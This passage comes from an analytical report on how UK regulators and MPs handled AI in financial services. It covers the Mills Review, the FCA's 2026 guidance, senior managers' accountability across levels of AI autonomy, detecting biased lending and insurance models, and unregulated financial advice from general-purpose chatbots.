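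Chris Coghlan, an MP on the Committee who had audited models of complex mortgage investments at a large bank in 2007, told the hearing that he had not had a clue what was in them. He was fairly sure that nobody else at the bank did either, except possibly the mathematicians who built them. Hall replied that those who lost the most in the crash had missed how much depended on the assumption that mortgages in different parts of the United States would not all go bad together. He compared this with the methods that firms now use to identify a model's most influential features. A manager could have a correct list of those features and still not ask what would happen if the relationship between them changed.

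The survey figures quoted at the hearing on how well firms understand their AI models were inconsistent. Mutton first said that only 34% of managers felt they fully understood the models they used, and later that 34% of institutions said they did not. Hall said that 46% reported a partial understanding. If so, at least 46% lacked a full understanding, and Mutton's first version must be right. Most firms were therefore using AI that they admitted they did not fully understand.

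### Cautious firms and reluctant ones

To reassure the MPs, Geale told them that firms were adopting AI cautiously, and he thought this was because of the Senior Managers Regime. "The buck stops with an individual," he said. But the FCA had also admitted that uncertainty about the rules was making firms reluctant to use AI.

The two are difficult to tell apart from outside. If a manager delays a lending model until someone has tested it on self-employed applicants, the regime is working as it should. If the same manager refuses a tool that summarises meetings because they cannot tell what the FCA expects, customers gain nothing. Clearer guidance on assurance would help reduce the second kind of delay without removing the first, so the MPs' request should have appealed to a regulator with an objective to support growth.

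The Personal Finance Society, a professional body for financial advisers, doubted that AI needed new rules, as did firms at the Bank of England's roundtables. *FS2/23*, the Bank's October 2023 summary of responses to its earlier discussion paper with the FCA, records that respondents also thought existing governance and the Senior Managers Regime were sufficient to deal with the risks of AI, though they suggested strengthening or clarifying parts of the guidance on models.

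The MPs had not asked for new rules, so the disagreement within TheCityUK is more relevant. Some of its members wanted the FCA to write non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios. Others wanted clarification only where evidence showed a clearly defined problem. The second group had some reason to be wary, because supervisors can start to treat examples meant as help as a checklist. A lender whose methods are sound but different would then have to defend them.

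### The FCA's reply in April

The FCA defended its existing rules in its April reply to the MPs, but it also promised further guidance after the January report, according to an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, republished in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The article says firms had found it hard to apply the rules to new and untested situations.

By June the promised guidance had become a "good and poor practice" publication, due later in the year. FOW (2026), a derivatives trade journal, quotes Henrike Mueller, who leads the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, as saying the publication had to draw on the latest industry practice and "answer the most urgent questions". The FCA was discussing with firms how they oversaw AI systems, monitored outcomes, explained decisions and treated vulnerable customers fairly.

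This format suited the MPs' first request better than their second. A lender can learn a lot about the Consumer Duty from seeing how another firm tests its model on vulnerable customers. But many practices fall between the good examples and the bad ones, and a manager worried about personal liability wants to know which of those practices the FCA would accept.

### Mills: keep the regime and watch how AI changes

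Mills judged the existing framework sound. He reported that respondents to his review wanted clarity on how to interpret it and had not asked to change it. No firm argued for a different model of accountability, though many were considering how to keep complying as they automated more of their work.

None of the financial firms asked for weaker liability, even though the people who run them would benefit personally from it. This is strong evidence that the industry could accept the regime, but executives may also have felt that asking their own regulator for less accountability would look bad.

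Mills expected the FCA to provide clarity regularly through supervision, enforcement, authorisation, the AI Lab and its Scale-up Unit. These channels are useful, but for most of the firms the FCA regulates they are a weaker remedy than published guidance, because a supervisor's advice reaches only the firm that receives it and enforcement clarifies a rule only after someone has broken it.

Mills concluded that the Senior Managers Regime still applies, but that firms and regulators "will need to work through how it operates" as AI becomes more autonomous. He connected this with his third recommendation, that the FCA monitor the transition to autonomous models and adapt its regulatory frameworks. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman took this to mean that the regime and the Consumer Duty would stay unchanged, and expected the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous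 AI. Mills had therefore confirmed that the MPs' question about managers was a real one, but left most of the answer to the FCA. Because his recommendation begins with monitoring, it might not have satisfied MPs who disliked the "wait and see" approach in January.

### Five human roles and one manager

Mills's most useful contribution to the argument about liability is his autonomy spectrum. He draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, and names the five stages after the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The legal test for a senior manager is the same at every stage, but the precautions that would count as reasonable change, as the lender's case illustrates.

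**Operator.** A loan officer asks an AI tool to summarise the plumber's bank statements, then decides whether to lend. The senior manager would need to make sure that staff know the tool's weaknesses and check the original documents when it matters. If the officer wrongly refuses the loan, they made the decision themselves and can give reasons for it.

**Collaborator.** The officer and the AI work on the application together. The AI suggests a way to average the applicant's income, the officer corrects it, and the AI recalculates. The officer is still closely involved, but it may be hard to tell afterwards which of them made a mistake, so a prudent manager would want a record of the exchange.

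The name **Consultant** is confusing because it refers to the human, although the AI does most of the work. Mills says in his summary that the AI compares options and makes a recommendation while the human decides, but his diagram shows the AI leading and the human giving guidance. The difference matters to a senior manager because an officer who decides can reject a refusal, while one who only gives guidance may not be able to. Mills warns that people may rely too much on the AI here and not challenge it enough. A manager should therefore know how often officers overrule the system. If they almost never do, it will be hard to argue that people are making the decisions.

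As an **approver**, the officer authorises a refusal that the AI has prepared. Mills cautions that human oversight is "not a simple safeguard". It weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or accept the model's output too readily. If the lender gives an officer ten seconds for each case, the officer's approval is a weak safeguard, and the manager who designed the job would have more to answer for than the officer.

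**Observer.** The AI accepts and refuses applicants continuously within limits the lender has set, while staff watch the results. No employee considered the plumber's application. The manager is accountable for the limits, the monitoring and the arrangements for stopping the system. Innovate Finance's objection is strongest here, because if the model's reasoning is obscure, there is no human reasoning to examine instead. The difficulty grows if the model keeps learning after deployment, because such systems, Mills notes, are harder to test and audit.

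As the AI does more, a senior manager spends less effort on supervising individual decisions and more on the design of the system that makes them. The manager is no less responsible, and some mistakes do more harm, because a badly chosen limit on the system can affect thousands of applicants before anyone notices.

Few firms had reached the last role by late 2026, judging by the 2% figure in that year's Bank and FCA survey. For most managers, the pressing problem was whether the people who were supposed to make or approve decisions were actually doing so.

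Mills expects retail firms to automate routine, easily reversible tasks first and to keep stronger controls on tasks that matter more to customers. A loan refusal is hard to classify because the lender can easily reverse it, but the applicant may already have borrowed elsewhere at a much higher rate.

### What the FCA published by December 2026

The FCA published its promised guidance, *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, on 19 October 2026, about ten weeks before the MPs' deadline, and updated the page on 1 December. The FCA took the examples from its supervision, its discussions with industry and the AI Lab's testing programmes. According to LawFuel, the guidance concentrates on three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance'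 on AI providers* that it also covered the danger of depending too heavily on suppliers.

On the same day the FCA released a speech by Rusu, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. According to LawFuel, Rusu confirmed in the speech that the regulator was building Mills's recommendations into its current work.

Professional advisers read the guidance in different ways. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone described it as a reminder that firms need clear accountability and proper controls. He thought insurers would have to distinguish between their uses of AI and match the controls to each, particularly where AI informs decisions with serious financial consequences for customers. Latham & Watkins expected closer supervision, so it told firms to compare each of their AI systems with the FCA's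 examples and be ready to show how they met the regulator's expectations.

Other lawyers expected more than that. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports their warnings of supervision and enforcement over failings the FCA had detected at more than 200 firms. Law firms have an interest in making regulation sound urgent. But if supervisors measure firms against the October examples, the examples will carry more weight than "good practice" implies, as some of TheCityUK's members had reason to fear.

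In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), published on 18 November, David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects, and that AI exposes a gap in the accountability of senior management. The criticism is serious because the main purpose of the guidance was to clarify those expectations.

The following week, on 19 November, the FCA opened an online resource that collects real examples of AI adoption across financial services. The FCA (2026) presented it as a way for firms to identify trends and opportunities. It may show a lender what its competitors are doing, but knowing that other firms use the same kind of model is only limited reassurance to a manager.

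Five days later, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy AI agents in finance. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. None of these publications was the joint code on AI expected from the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. That code could matter a good deal to someone contesting an automated refusal.

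The FCA had met much of the MPs' first request by publishing practical examples on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers on time. Three areas may fall short of the "comprehensive" guidance the Committee wanted, but lenders had much more to work with in December than in January.

The second request was only partly met. The October guidance covers governance and accountability, and the November page repeats that senior managers remain responsible for AI agents, which hardly anyone had disputed. The MPs had asked how much assurance a manager needs, and if Rundle is right, that was still unclear. The plumber's lender could copy the good examples and avoid the bad ones, but its managers might not learn whether they had done enough until the FCA investigated a similar case.

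## Whether the FCA can detect harm from firms' AI

The FCA can investigate a case like the plumber's only if it finds out that something went wrong. Wiles reports that the authorities promised in April to intervene over AI in a risk-based and proportionate way. In practice, this means concentrating on the firms and products that look most dangerous, so a regulator has to be good at spotting them. The MPs had spent part of 2025 asking whether the FCA was good at this, after hearing how AI can produce decisions that nobody can explain and shut out customers already at a disadvantage.

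### How a model shuts people out

On 24 June 2025 the Treasury Committee heard from Sandra Wachter, the Oxford professor whose remark about opaque models Grady later put to the regulators, and Galina Andreeva, director of the Credit Research Centre at the University of Edinburgh Business School. Both said that a model trained on past decisions will reproduce the discrimination in them. For example, if a bank lent to women less often than to men with similar finances, a model trained on its lending records will repeat that pattern. Andreeva added that AI reflects such inequalities more closely than older statistical models do because it is more powerful.

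Removing sensitive information does not solve the problem, because a model that never receives an applicant's ethnicity may still infer it from a postcode. Wachter told the MPs that AI had made redlining, the practice of denying services to particular neighbourhoods, more common in finance. She also gave a deliberately silly example of a credit model that favours dog owners. Most London landlords refuse pets, so a Londoner with a dog is more likely to own a home, and the model would be favouring wealthier applicants. Equality law does not protect people without dogs, and nobody at the lender would think to check how the model treated them.

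Some people are shut out because firms know too little about them. Andreeva said that certain groups lack the records that lenders and insurers need, and she wanted firms to explore other kinds of data. Rusu made a similar case to the MPs in October. She said that someone from a high-crime postcode might once have struggled to borrow, but can now show a lender that they have a well-paid job. She argued that a firm with more information will be better at offering credit or insurance. More information probably does make a firm more accurate, which helps people whom a crude rule misjudged, but not people whom the firm can now correctly identify as expensive.

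Insurance is the clearest example. Wachter described a policy as a bet between a customer and an insurer, neither of whom knows the future. If the insurer can use exercise data from the customer's phone, it knows far more about the odds than the customer. Even if its model makes no errors, the insurer can then keep the healthy customers and drop the rest, which defeats the purpose of pooling risk.

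Bobby Dean, a member of the Committee, asked the FCA in October about a life insurance premium that rises when the customer walks less. Geale replied that the insurer would have to explain such terms at the start. He accepted that data might become good enough to put people from certain communities at risk of exclusion. He called that a question of social policy, because the FCA cannot force insurers to insure or lenders to lend.

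Opacity makes all of these harms harder to find. For individual decisions, Wachter recommended a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer what would have changed the result. A lender might tell a rejected applicant with an income of £40,000 that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £50,000. If the lender said that owning a dog would have secured the loan, the applicant would know at once that something was odd. But each explanation covers only one decision, and somebody has to compare thousands of decisions to learn whether a lender treats one group worse than another.

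### Lenders do not know whom they are refusing

That comparison requires data that lenders mostly do not have. Andreeva said banks so feared accusations of discrimination that they had stopped collecting sensitive information. They have their customers' age and gender, which they can work out from marketing data, but not characteristics such as ethnicity. She interprets equality law as also preventing firms from giving AI this information, even to monitor results. People in the industry had told her that banks would be reluctant to ask for it even if the law allowed them to, because customers might think the request unethical. She suggested a "golden sample", a shared set of data for testing whether outcomes are fair.

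There is also no agreed definition of a fair outcome. A lender could aim to accept the same proportion of men and women, but Andreeva said there were 20 other measures. Wachter has developed one, conditional demographic disparity, which tests whether a group makes up a larger share of the people refused than of the people accepted, after allowing for relevant differences such as income. Amazon and IBM have adopted it, and a Dutch campaign group used it to uncover discrimination in student finance, for which the education minister apologised.

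Wachter wanted bias testing to be mandatory. She also warned that two-thirds of the most common tests do not comply with UK and European law, mainly because their developers had American law in mind. A lender could therefore, in good faith, use a test that does not comply.

The two professors explained convincingly how AI could discriminate, but they gave the MPs little measured evidence that it was doing so in British finance. Wachter's best-documented case was about Dutch students. Geale told the Committee that an FCA research note on insurance had found no evidence of systemic bias, and Rusu mentioned new FCA research on bias in mortgages. The strength of the insurance finding depends on how well the researchers could tell which customers belonged to which group. If firms do not record the relevant characteristics, it is hard to show whether they discriminate.

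### What the MPs asked

Another member, John Glen, had suggested at the Treasury Committee's first hearing, on 7 May 2025, that firms would be tempted to avoid customers who are costly to serve, and that such people could be "screened out without anyone knowing about it". Jana Mackintosh of the banking trade body UK Finance replied that adopting AI should not change a firm's culture. Glen said it clearly could in a very competitive industry, and asked what safeguards there would be before a scandal. Mackintosh mentioned firms' conversations with regulators about the Consumer Duty, and said firms would "hopefully" detect risks as they emerged.

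When the Treasury Committee questioned the FCA on 15 October, Hillier asked whether the regulator had the skills to keep ahead of such a fast-moving technology. Rusu said that all staff had received AI training. Geale said that supervisors needed to be able to question how a model fits together.

Glen doubted that this would be enough for the most advanced firms, whose models might begin in one of the FCA's testing programmes but then develop well beyond what the regulator had seen. He asked whether the FCA needed more specialists who could investigate proactively, and suggested that Geale was describing an older approach to regulation. Geale thought detailed rules would be more likely to miss things because the technology was moving so fast, but he agreed that FCA staff had to be able to question what they saw.

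Rusu, answering as a data scientist, said she would test a model by comparing its inputs with its outputs. She gave the example of a model that predicts the performance of chief executives and is trained on nine men and one woman. A data scientist can add artificial examples so that the imbalance does not distort later predictions. This is a recognised technique, but it requires knowing which of the ten is the woman. Andreeva had told the same committee four months earlier that lenders usually lack the equivalent information about ethnicity.

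Geale admitted that the FCA would not itself spot a rogue piece of data. Supervisors look for its effects on customers, so how well they can detect hidden errors depends on how visible those effects are.

### How outcome-based supervision works

The firm makes the first checks itself. Before launching a product, it decides what customers should get from it, and after the launch it tests whether they are getting it. The plumber's lender should have done both. Geale mentioned dedicated AI risk committees as an example of good practice.

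The FCA looks outside firms for signs of trouble. Geale listed customer complaints, the experience of the Financial Ombudsman Service and trends in the products that firms sell. Rusu added social media, calls to the FCA's supervision hub and measures of outcomes for vulnerable customers. If something seems wrong, supervisors can ask the firm for its evidence and, where the harm is significant, expect it to put things right for the customers affected.

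Glen asked whether the FCA had taken enforcement action against any firm for not meeting its transparency expectations. Geale was not aware of any concluded case, but said that supervisors often got results without enforcement action. When the FCA told firms that they were not explaining savings options clearly enough, many customers moved money out of instant-access accounts they did not need. This worked well for savings, where rates are public and anyone can compare them, but a supervisor needs data from the lender to compare refused loans in the same way.

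Complaints help the FCA detect harm when customers know that they have lost something. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong closing date for an account, or an automated system rejects a valid insurance claim, the customer has a reason to complain even without knowing that AI was involved. Enough similar complaints will lead supervisors to the firm, which can then trace the fault.

Other harms leave the customer with nothing obvious to complain about. Someone wrongly refused a loan may assume their finances were not good enough. A driver who pays £60 too much for insurance does not see what the same insurer would have charged a neighbour. A customer who never receives an offer does not know it existed.

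A lender's AI can harm hundreds of people and leave little sign of it. Suppose a hypothetical lender receives 100,000 applications a year, 5,000 of them from self-employed people, and its model wrongly refuses one in ten of the self-employed applicants, or 500 people. If one in a hundred of those complains, the lender receives five complaints a year. Its overall acceptance rate falls by only half a percentage point, which a manager could easily attribute to the economy. The lender will find the problem if it checks the results for self-employed people separately, but otherwise both it and the FCA may miss it.

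The method is also weak when the firm intends the result. Geale's supervisors look for a difference between what a firm expected and what its customers got, so they would find none if an insurer planned to lose its most expensive customers and then lost them. The FCA would have to object to the plan itself. Andreeva thought the Consumer Duty offered some protection here because firms must put customers' needs first, but Geale's comment about not being able to force insurers to insure suggests this protection is limited.

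Glen also asked whether the FCA published data that would let the Committee judge whether vulnerable groups and ethnic minorities were doing better or worse. Geale cited the insurance research and said that in 2026 the FCA would probably go into a series of insurers and ask exactly how they used AI in pricing. This is a better way to find hidden harms than monitoring complaints, because the FCA does not have to wait for customers to notice them.

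### The testing programmes

The FCA sees much more of a firm's AI through its two testing programmes, the Supercharged Sandbox for products still in development and AI Live Testing for more advanced ones. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* (2025) explains that AI Live Testing is voluntary and that applicants must have a working proof of concept and compete for a place.

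Hillier asked Rusu to explain in simple English what happens in a test. Rusu described a firm that wanted to replace a chatbot that customers type into with one that could hold a conversation. The firm would have to limit the questions the chatbot could answer, so that it would decline to give advice if a customer asked about their personal situation. She said firms should have no problem letting the FCA see each step.

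According to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*, the first group in AI Live Testing included NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows, Gain Credit, Homeprotect and Snorkl. The FCA and its technical partner, Advai, advised them on how to develop and assess their systems. Firms were exploring AI for debt resolution, financial advice and complaints, among other uses. The FCA's *FS25/5* (2025) says the regulator also wanted the work to inform how it supervises AI.

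Few firms can take part in the FCA's AI live testing. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA feedback statement 25/5 AI live testing* (2025) reports that the FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, though it might accept more. Twenty firms would be one in 2,500 of those it regulates. Dean told Rusu that financial technology companies used to get into the FCA's sandbox more easily, and that firms would feel much safer launching a product after going through it. He asked whether more money would allow the FCA to admit more firms.

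"Not necessarily," Rusu replied. She said the FCA had doubled the number of firms it took for these groups, but that she had held the acceptance rate steady so that it chose only good applications that could make a difference to the market.

Her policy suits a programme meant to encourage innovation, but it makes the programme a poor way to find harm. A firm that volunteers to show the regulator its model is probably more careful than average, and a lender that has never tested its model on self-employed applicants is unlikely to apply. Testing before launch also cannot show how a model will behave after two years of changes, which was part of Glen's concern.

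The FCA promised an evaluation report on AI Live Testing at the end of a roughly 12-month process that began in October 2025. Its October 2026 guidance includes examples from the programmes, which can help firms that did not take part. But an evaluation would be more informative about detection if it included the number of faults that testers found and whether the firms would have found them anyway.

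### Mills: look across firms

Mills agrees that supervising one firm at a time will miss some harms. His sixth recommendation is that the FCA build what he calls an agentic supervisory model, in which AI tools help staff supervise individual firms and look for patterns across many of them.

For individual firms, the tools would sort the documents that firms submit, compare their evidence with the FCA's expectations and draft requests for more information. Mills would let the AI prepare an action for a supervisor to approve, but not act on its own while people only watched. Rusu told the MPs in October 2025 that the FCA was already using AI to transcribe calls, review documents and analyse networks of people and companies, and that enforcement research that might have taken months could take hours.

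The second part matters more for the harms the MPs heard about. The FCA would combine complaints, prices and Consumer Duty results from many firms in near real time. Mills gives the example of a widely used model whose behaviour changes after an update. Each firm might see an effect too small to make it act, even though the total harm was large.

Suppose 20 lenders of the size described above all buy the same credit model. Together they would wrongly refuse 10,000 self-employed people a year, but each would receive only five complaints, giving a supervisor looking at any one lender little reason to worry. A system that combined all 100 complaints with data on which lenders shared a supplier would have a much better chance of finding the cause. Adding the lenders' acceptance rates for self-employed people might improve its chances further, because those rates don't depend on anyone complaining.

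Whether the FCA can detect harm depends on what firms report. Data on employment status is easy to get because lenders already ask for it. But if a model disadvantages an ethnic group and lenders have not recorded ethnicity, combining their data will not reveal the pattern directly, however good the FCA's software is. Mills says his approach needs timely, structured data on outcomes, and he recommends a detailed study of the data required. To cover discrimination, that study would have to address the problem Andreeva raised as well as the technical ones.

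Mills acknowledges other difficulties. Smaller firms may need simpler systems and more time. The FCA would have to decide how large an anomaly should prompt it to act, so that closer monitoring does not discourage firms from taking reasonable risks. The FCA's own AI would have to be explainable and meet the other standards it sets for firms. Mills's warning that people may approve an AI's work too readily also applies to supervisors, especially if the new system sends them more alerts than they can investigate.

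### A larger AI Lab

His fourth recommendation is to expand the AI Lab so that the FCA can assess models and systems itself, without relying solely on what firms and developers tell it. FCA staff would work with developers and researchers while a model was still being built. At present, the FCA might learn about a flaw in a credit model after a lender has used the model on thousands of people. With the expanded Lab, it might find the flaw before lenders buy the model and prevent the same mistake at many firms.

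This is a good answer to Glen's question about specialists, but Mills wants the Lab to focus most on emerging designs and more capable models. The discrimination that Wachter and Andreeva described does not require either. Andreeva said financial institutions had used predictive AI for decades, and she did not know of much generative AI in credit risk. If the Lab concentrates on the newest models, it could give too little attention to the older ones that lenders use to decide who gets a loan.

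Mills also says the Lab should not certify models or duplicate existing tests. Certification would take a lot of work, and lenders might stop checking certified models themselves. But without certification, a firm could buy a model the FCA had never examined.

### Bias and exclusion in the review

On bias, Mills largely agrees with what the professors told the MPs. He writes that complex models may use information that stands in for a protected characteristic or for vulnerability. Some people could then pay more, or lose access to a product, because of patterns linked to disadvantage rather than genuine risk, and firms will need to be able to tell the two apart. He adds that if many firms use similar models, they could all withdraw from the same group of customers, so someone like the plumber could not just go to another lender.

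Companies already design websites to steer customers, for example by making it awkward to cancel. Mills also describes how AI could work out which prompts or obstacles are most effective on each person and change them as that person uses the service. This would be particularly hard to detect, because customers who each see something different cannot easily compare their experiences, and a supervisor who opens the app will not see what they saw. He therefore considers testing and records that an auditor can check to be essential.

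Some people may lose out because they do not use AI. In the survey for the review, 45% of adults saw no benefit in using it to manage their money from day to day, and 24% said that nothing would encourage them to use it. These people were generally older and on lower incomes. Mills wants firms to keep other routes open for customers who need them, including some disabled people and people who face language barriers. This kind of exclusion should be easier for the FCA to notice, because customers usually know when they cannot reach a human.

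Mills's specific suggestions on vulnerable customers are cautious. He says the FCA could consider AI's effects in any future review of its guidance on vulnerability or the Consumer Duty, and could publish examples of good and poor practice. The FCA was already preparing such examples for its October guidance.

### Since July

The FCA has taken some steps relevant to detecting harm. Its July findings cover how firms monitor customer outcomes, which its own supervision relies on, though the lighter set of indicators for smaller firms may leave it with less detailed data to compare across the market. Rusu said in October that the FCA was also building Mills's recommendations into its current work.

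Law360 reported that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 firms, which suggests the regulator can find weaknesses when it looks for them. Finding a weak control is easier than finding the people it harmed, because a supervisor can ask to see a firm's tests but cannot ask about customers the firm never identified. The FCA could require lenders to break down their refusals by employment status or age. A breakdown by ethnicity or disability would be harder, because the FCA would need Parliament's help if Andreeva is right about equality law.

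## Financial advice from general-purpose AI tools

The FCA can ask a lender for evidence of how its AI treats customers, but it has much less power over OpenAI when somebody asks its chatbot, ChatGPT, where to put their savings. The Treasury Committee heard that general-purpose AI tools were giving people unregulated financial advice that could mislead them. The MPs' January report listed this as a risk to consumers but made no recommendation about it.

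The guidance MPs did ask for would not have helped much, because the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to firms the FCA has authorised, and explaining them more clearly would not extend them to companies outside the regulatory perimeter. Mills went further than the MPs on this complaint by making the perimeter the subject of his first recommendation.

### One question, three places to ask it

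The Financial Services and Markets Act makes it a crime to carry on a regulated activity in the UK as a business without authorisation or an exemption. A government order lists these activities, including advising on investments, which broadly means telling an investor whether to buy, sell or keep a particular investment. Telling someone to buy a named fund is specific enough to count, but saying that shares have usually beaten cash over long periods is too general.

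Since 2018, most authorised firms have faced a narrower test of what counts as regulated advice. For them, it means a personal recommendation, which a firm either presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances. Unauthorised companies still face the wider test.

Suppose a 50-year-old nurse has £20,000 in a savings account that pays 1% interest. She wants to know whether to move it into a particular fund that buys shares in technology companies. She could ask a financial adviser, her bank's chatbot or a general-purpose AI tool.

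| Who answers | What she hears | Is it regulated advice? | Where she could seek compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised adviser | A recommendation to buy the fund, after questions about her income, debts and plans | Yes, and it must be suitable for her | The adviser, then the Financial Ombudsman Service, or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme if the adviser has gone out of business |
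| Bank's chatbot | An explanation of what the fund holds and how it could lose value | No, but the bank must still not mislead her | The bank, then the Ombudsman |
| Bank's chatbot | A suggestion the bank has designed for customers with a lot of spare cash | No, but since April 2026 this has been a separate regulated service, called targeted support | The bank, then the Ombudsman |
| Bank's chatbot | A statement that the fund is right for her | Yes, and the bank needs permission to give it | The bank, then the Ombudsman |
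| General-purpose AI tool | Any of these answers, possibly in the same words | No, in the FCA's view | The company that runs the tool, then the courts |

None of these routes would pay her just because the fund fell. The Ombudsman would ask whether the recommendation was suitable when the adviser made it. She would have a good case if she had told the adviser that she needed the money for a new roof the following year, because a technology fund would have been a poor choice. If she had told an AI tool about the roof and got the same recommendation, she would have to sue. She could argue that the company had been negligent or had broken consumer law, but the company would point to its terms of use, and her legal costs could easily exceed her loss.

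She would probably buy the fund through an authorised investment platform. The Ombudsman could hear a complaint about the platform's service, such as a delayed order, but a platform that only carries out her instruction is not responsible for the advice that led to it.

A bank's chatbot may also decline to give a customer any advice, like the voice chatbot that Rusu described to the MPs. She can then ask ChatGPT instead, giving it her salary, mortgage and age, and will probably get an answer.

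### Has the FCA drawn the line in the right place?

The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The distinction is easy to apply because a regulator can usually tell what a company built a product to do.

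A distinction between general-purpose and specialised AI tools is harder to find in the law. The order that defines advice mainly concerns what somebody tells an investor, and a recommendation to buy a named fund has the same content whatever else the software can do. Purpose does matter in an exemption for newspapers and news services whose main purpose is not to advise on investments or help people buy them. But the exemption suits publications that give every reader the same words, and it fits poorly with a reply to one person about their savings.

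Fatchett (2026), of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, argued in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", but acknowledged "genuine legal complications". Some are easy to see. The law assumes that a person gives advice, so a court would have to decide whether a company is advising when its model produces a sentence that nobody at the company wrote or read. Many providers are based abroad. The user also shapes the answer, and may have pressed the chatbot to name a fund after it initially declined.

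If Fatchett is right, some of the world's largest technology companies could be committing a criminal offence in Britain every day. The FCA would then have to prosecute them, persuade them to stop or explain why it was doing neither. This gives the regulator a practical reason to prefer its present reading of the law, whether or not that reading is correct. Companies will follow the FCA's view until a court rules on the question.

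### What the consumer research found

Mills's main evidence about the public is Yonder Consulting's April survey, which had 5,026 respondents according to EconoTimes. About 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Asked about a case in which such a tool gave advice on investment options, only 40% correctly said that there was no formal route for recourse if the advice went wrong, and the rest were wrong or did not know.

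Mills writes that one in five UK adults "are already open to AI making decisions for them". The survey question was more cautious, describing a tool that could act autonomously within instructions or goals the user had set in advance, and 20% said they would probably or definitely use one if it were available. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the same people as those who "may be likely to use" such AI. The figure is a better measure of interest than of future use, because what people say about a product they have never tried is weak evidence of what they will do.

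If the sample of more than 5,000 respondents resembles a random one, chance alone should move these results by little more than one percentage point. But the sample left out people without an everyday bank account. Mills puts the number of unbanked people at around 900,000, and they include some of those who might need free financial help the most.

The FCA ran a smaller survey on 24 July, of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. EconoTimes reports that 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, while *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) gives the figure as 40% of young investors. A sample this small has a margin of error of about four points, and more for any group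 within it, so the difference hardly matters. The 80% figure describes young people who were already interested in investing, and the share among the wider public could be far lower.

In the review's research, demand for AI that makes decisions was strongest where choices felt complex or high-stakes, particularly in debt advice, pensions and investments. Mistakes in these areas can also be the hardest to undo. For example, someone who gives up a guaranteed pension usually cannot get it back.

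The research also helps explain why Mills did not call for a ban on such answers. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, and he estimates that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. An extra percentage point of interest would earn the owners of that money £3 billion a year. For the nurse, the realistic alternative to ChatGPT may be no advice at all. If she followed a chatbot's advice to forget the technology fund and find a savings account paying 4%, she would earn an extra £600 a year. Advice about ordinary savings accounts is not a regulated activity.

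### Recommendation 1: review the perimeter

Mills asked the FCA to examine, within three to six months, the scale, nature and impact of general-purpose language models that operate outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the examination should include how consumers use these models for savings, investments and pensions. Aveni, which sells AI software to financial firms, adds mortgages and debt management.

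According to Aveni, Mills uses the term "advice-like support" for what these models already provide, which is highly personalised output that would count as regulated advice if it came from inside the regulatory perimeter. The term is useful because it describes the output rather than the tool's intended purpose. After examining how people use such support, the FCA could amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the perimeter, or keep its current approach.

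New guidance would be the quickest change, because the FCA already publishes an interpretation of the regulatory perimeter and can revise it. The FCA could state, for example, that a tool gives regulated advice if it asks about someone's finances and then names a product. Guidance cannot extend the law, and a court could disagree with it. But companies would take it seriously, because giving regulated advice without authorisation is a criminal offence.

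HM Treasury is responsible for changing the regulatory perimeter. It can add a regulated activity through an order that Parliament approves, without a new Act, as it did for targeted support. It could create a similar activity for personalised financial answers from AI.

Even an order can take years. In a February 2021 review for the FCA, its former interim chief executive Christopher Woolard called for urgent regulation of buy now, pay later loans. The government agreed the same day, but the new rules were not due to start until 15 July 2026, more than five years later. If AI tools change as much in the next five years as they have in the last two, an order that describes today's chatbots might be out of date before it takes effect.

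Keeping the current approach would require the least effort from the FCA. It might be right if the review found that people mostly use chatbots for explanations, but it would be much harder to defend if many of them were moving pensions on a chatbot's recommendation.

Mills also wanted the FCA to monitor whether it could later adjust targeted support so that authorised firms could use AI to tailor suggestions more closely to each customer. At present a bank may make a suggestion to the nurse as one of a group of similar customers. If it could take more of her own circumstances into account, she would have less reason to use an unregulated tool, and the FCA could achieve this without authorising any AI company.

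### Should the UK regulate AI models directly?

On the day the FCA published the review, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* that Mills thought the UK should consider whether models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulating as they shape decisions about money. Direct regulation could mean treating the provider as a financial firm when its product gives financial advice, which would fit the UK's technology-neutral approach.

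It could also mean rules for the model itself, such as tests that a developer must pass before releasing it. This would be a much bigger step, because the FCA would be judging a product that people also use to write code and plan holidays, based on just one of its many uses. It would almost certainly require an Act of Parliament, and ministers might well give the job to another regulator.

Mills did not ask for either. Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright said in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* that Mills was "not proposing an immediate crackdown on Big Tech". Herbst thought Mills had raised a fundamental question about how the rules should adapt if consumers come to rely on a few technology companies for financial decisions.

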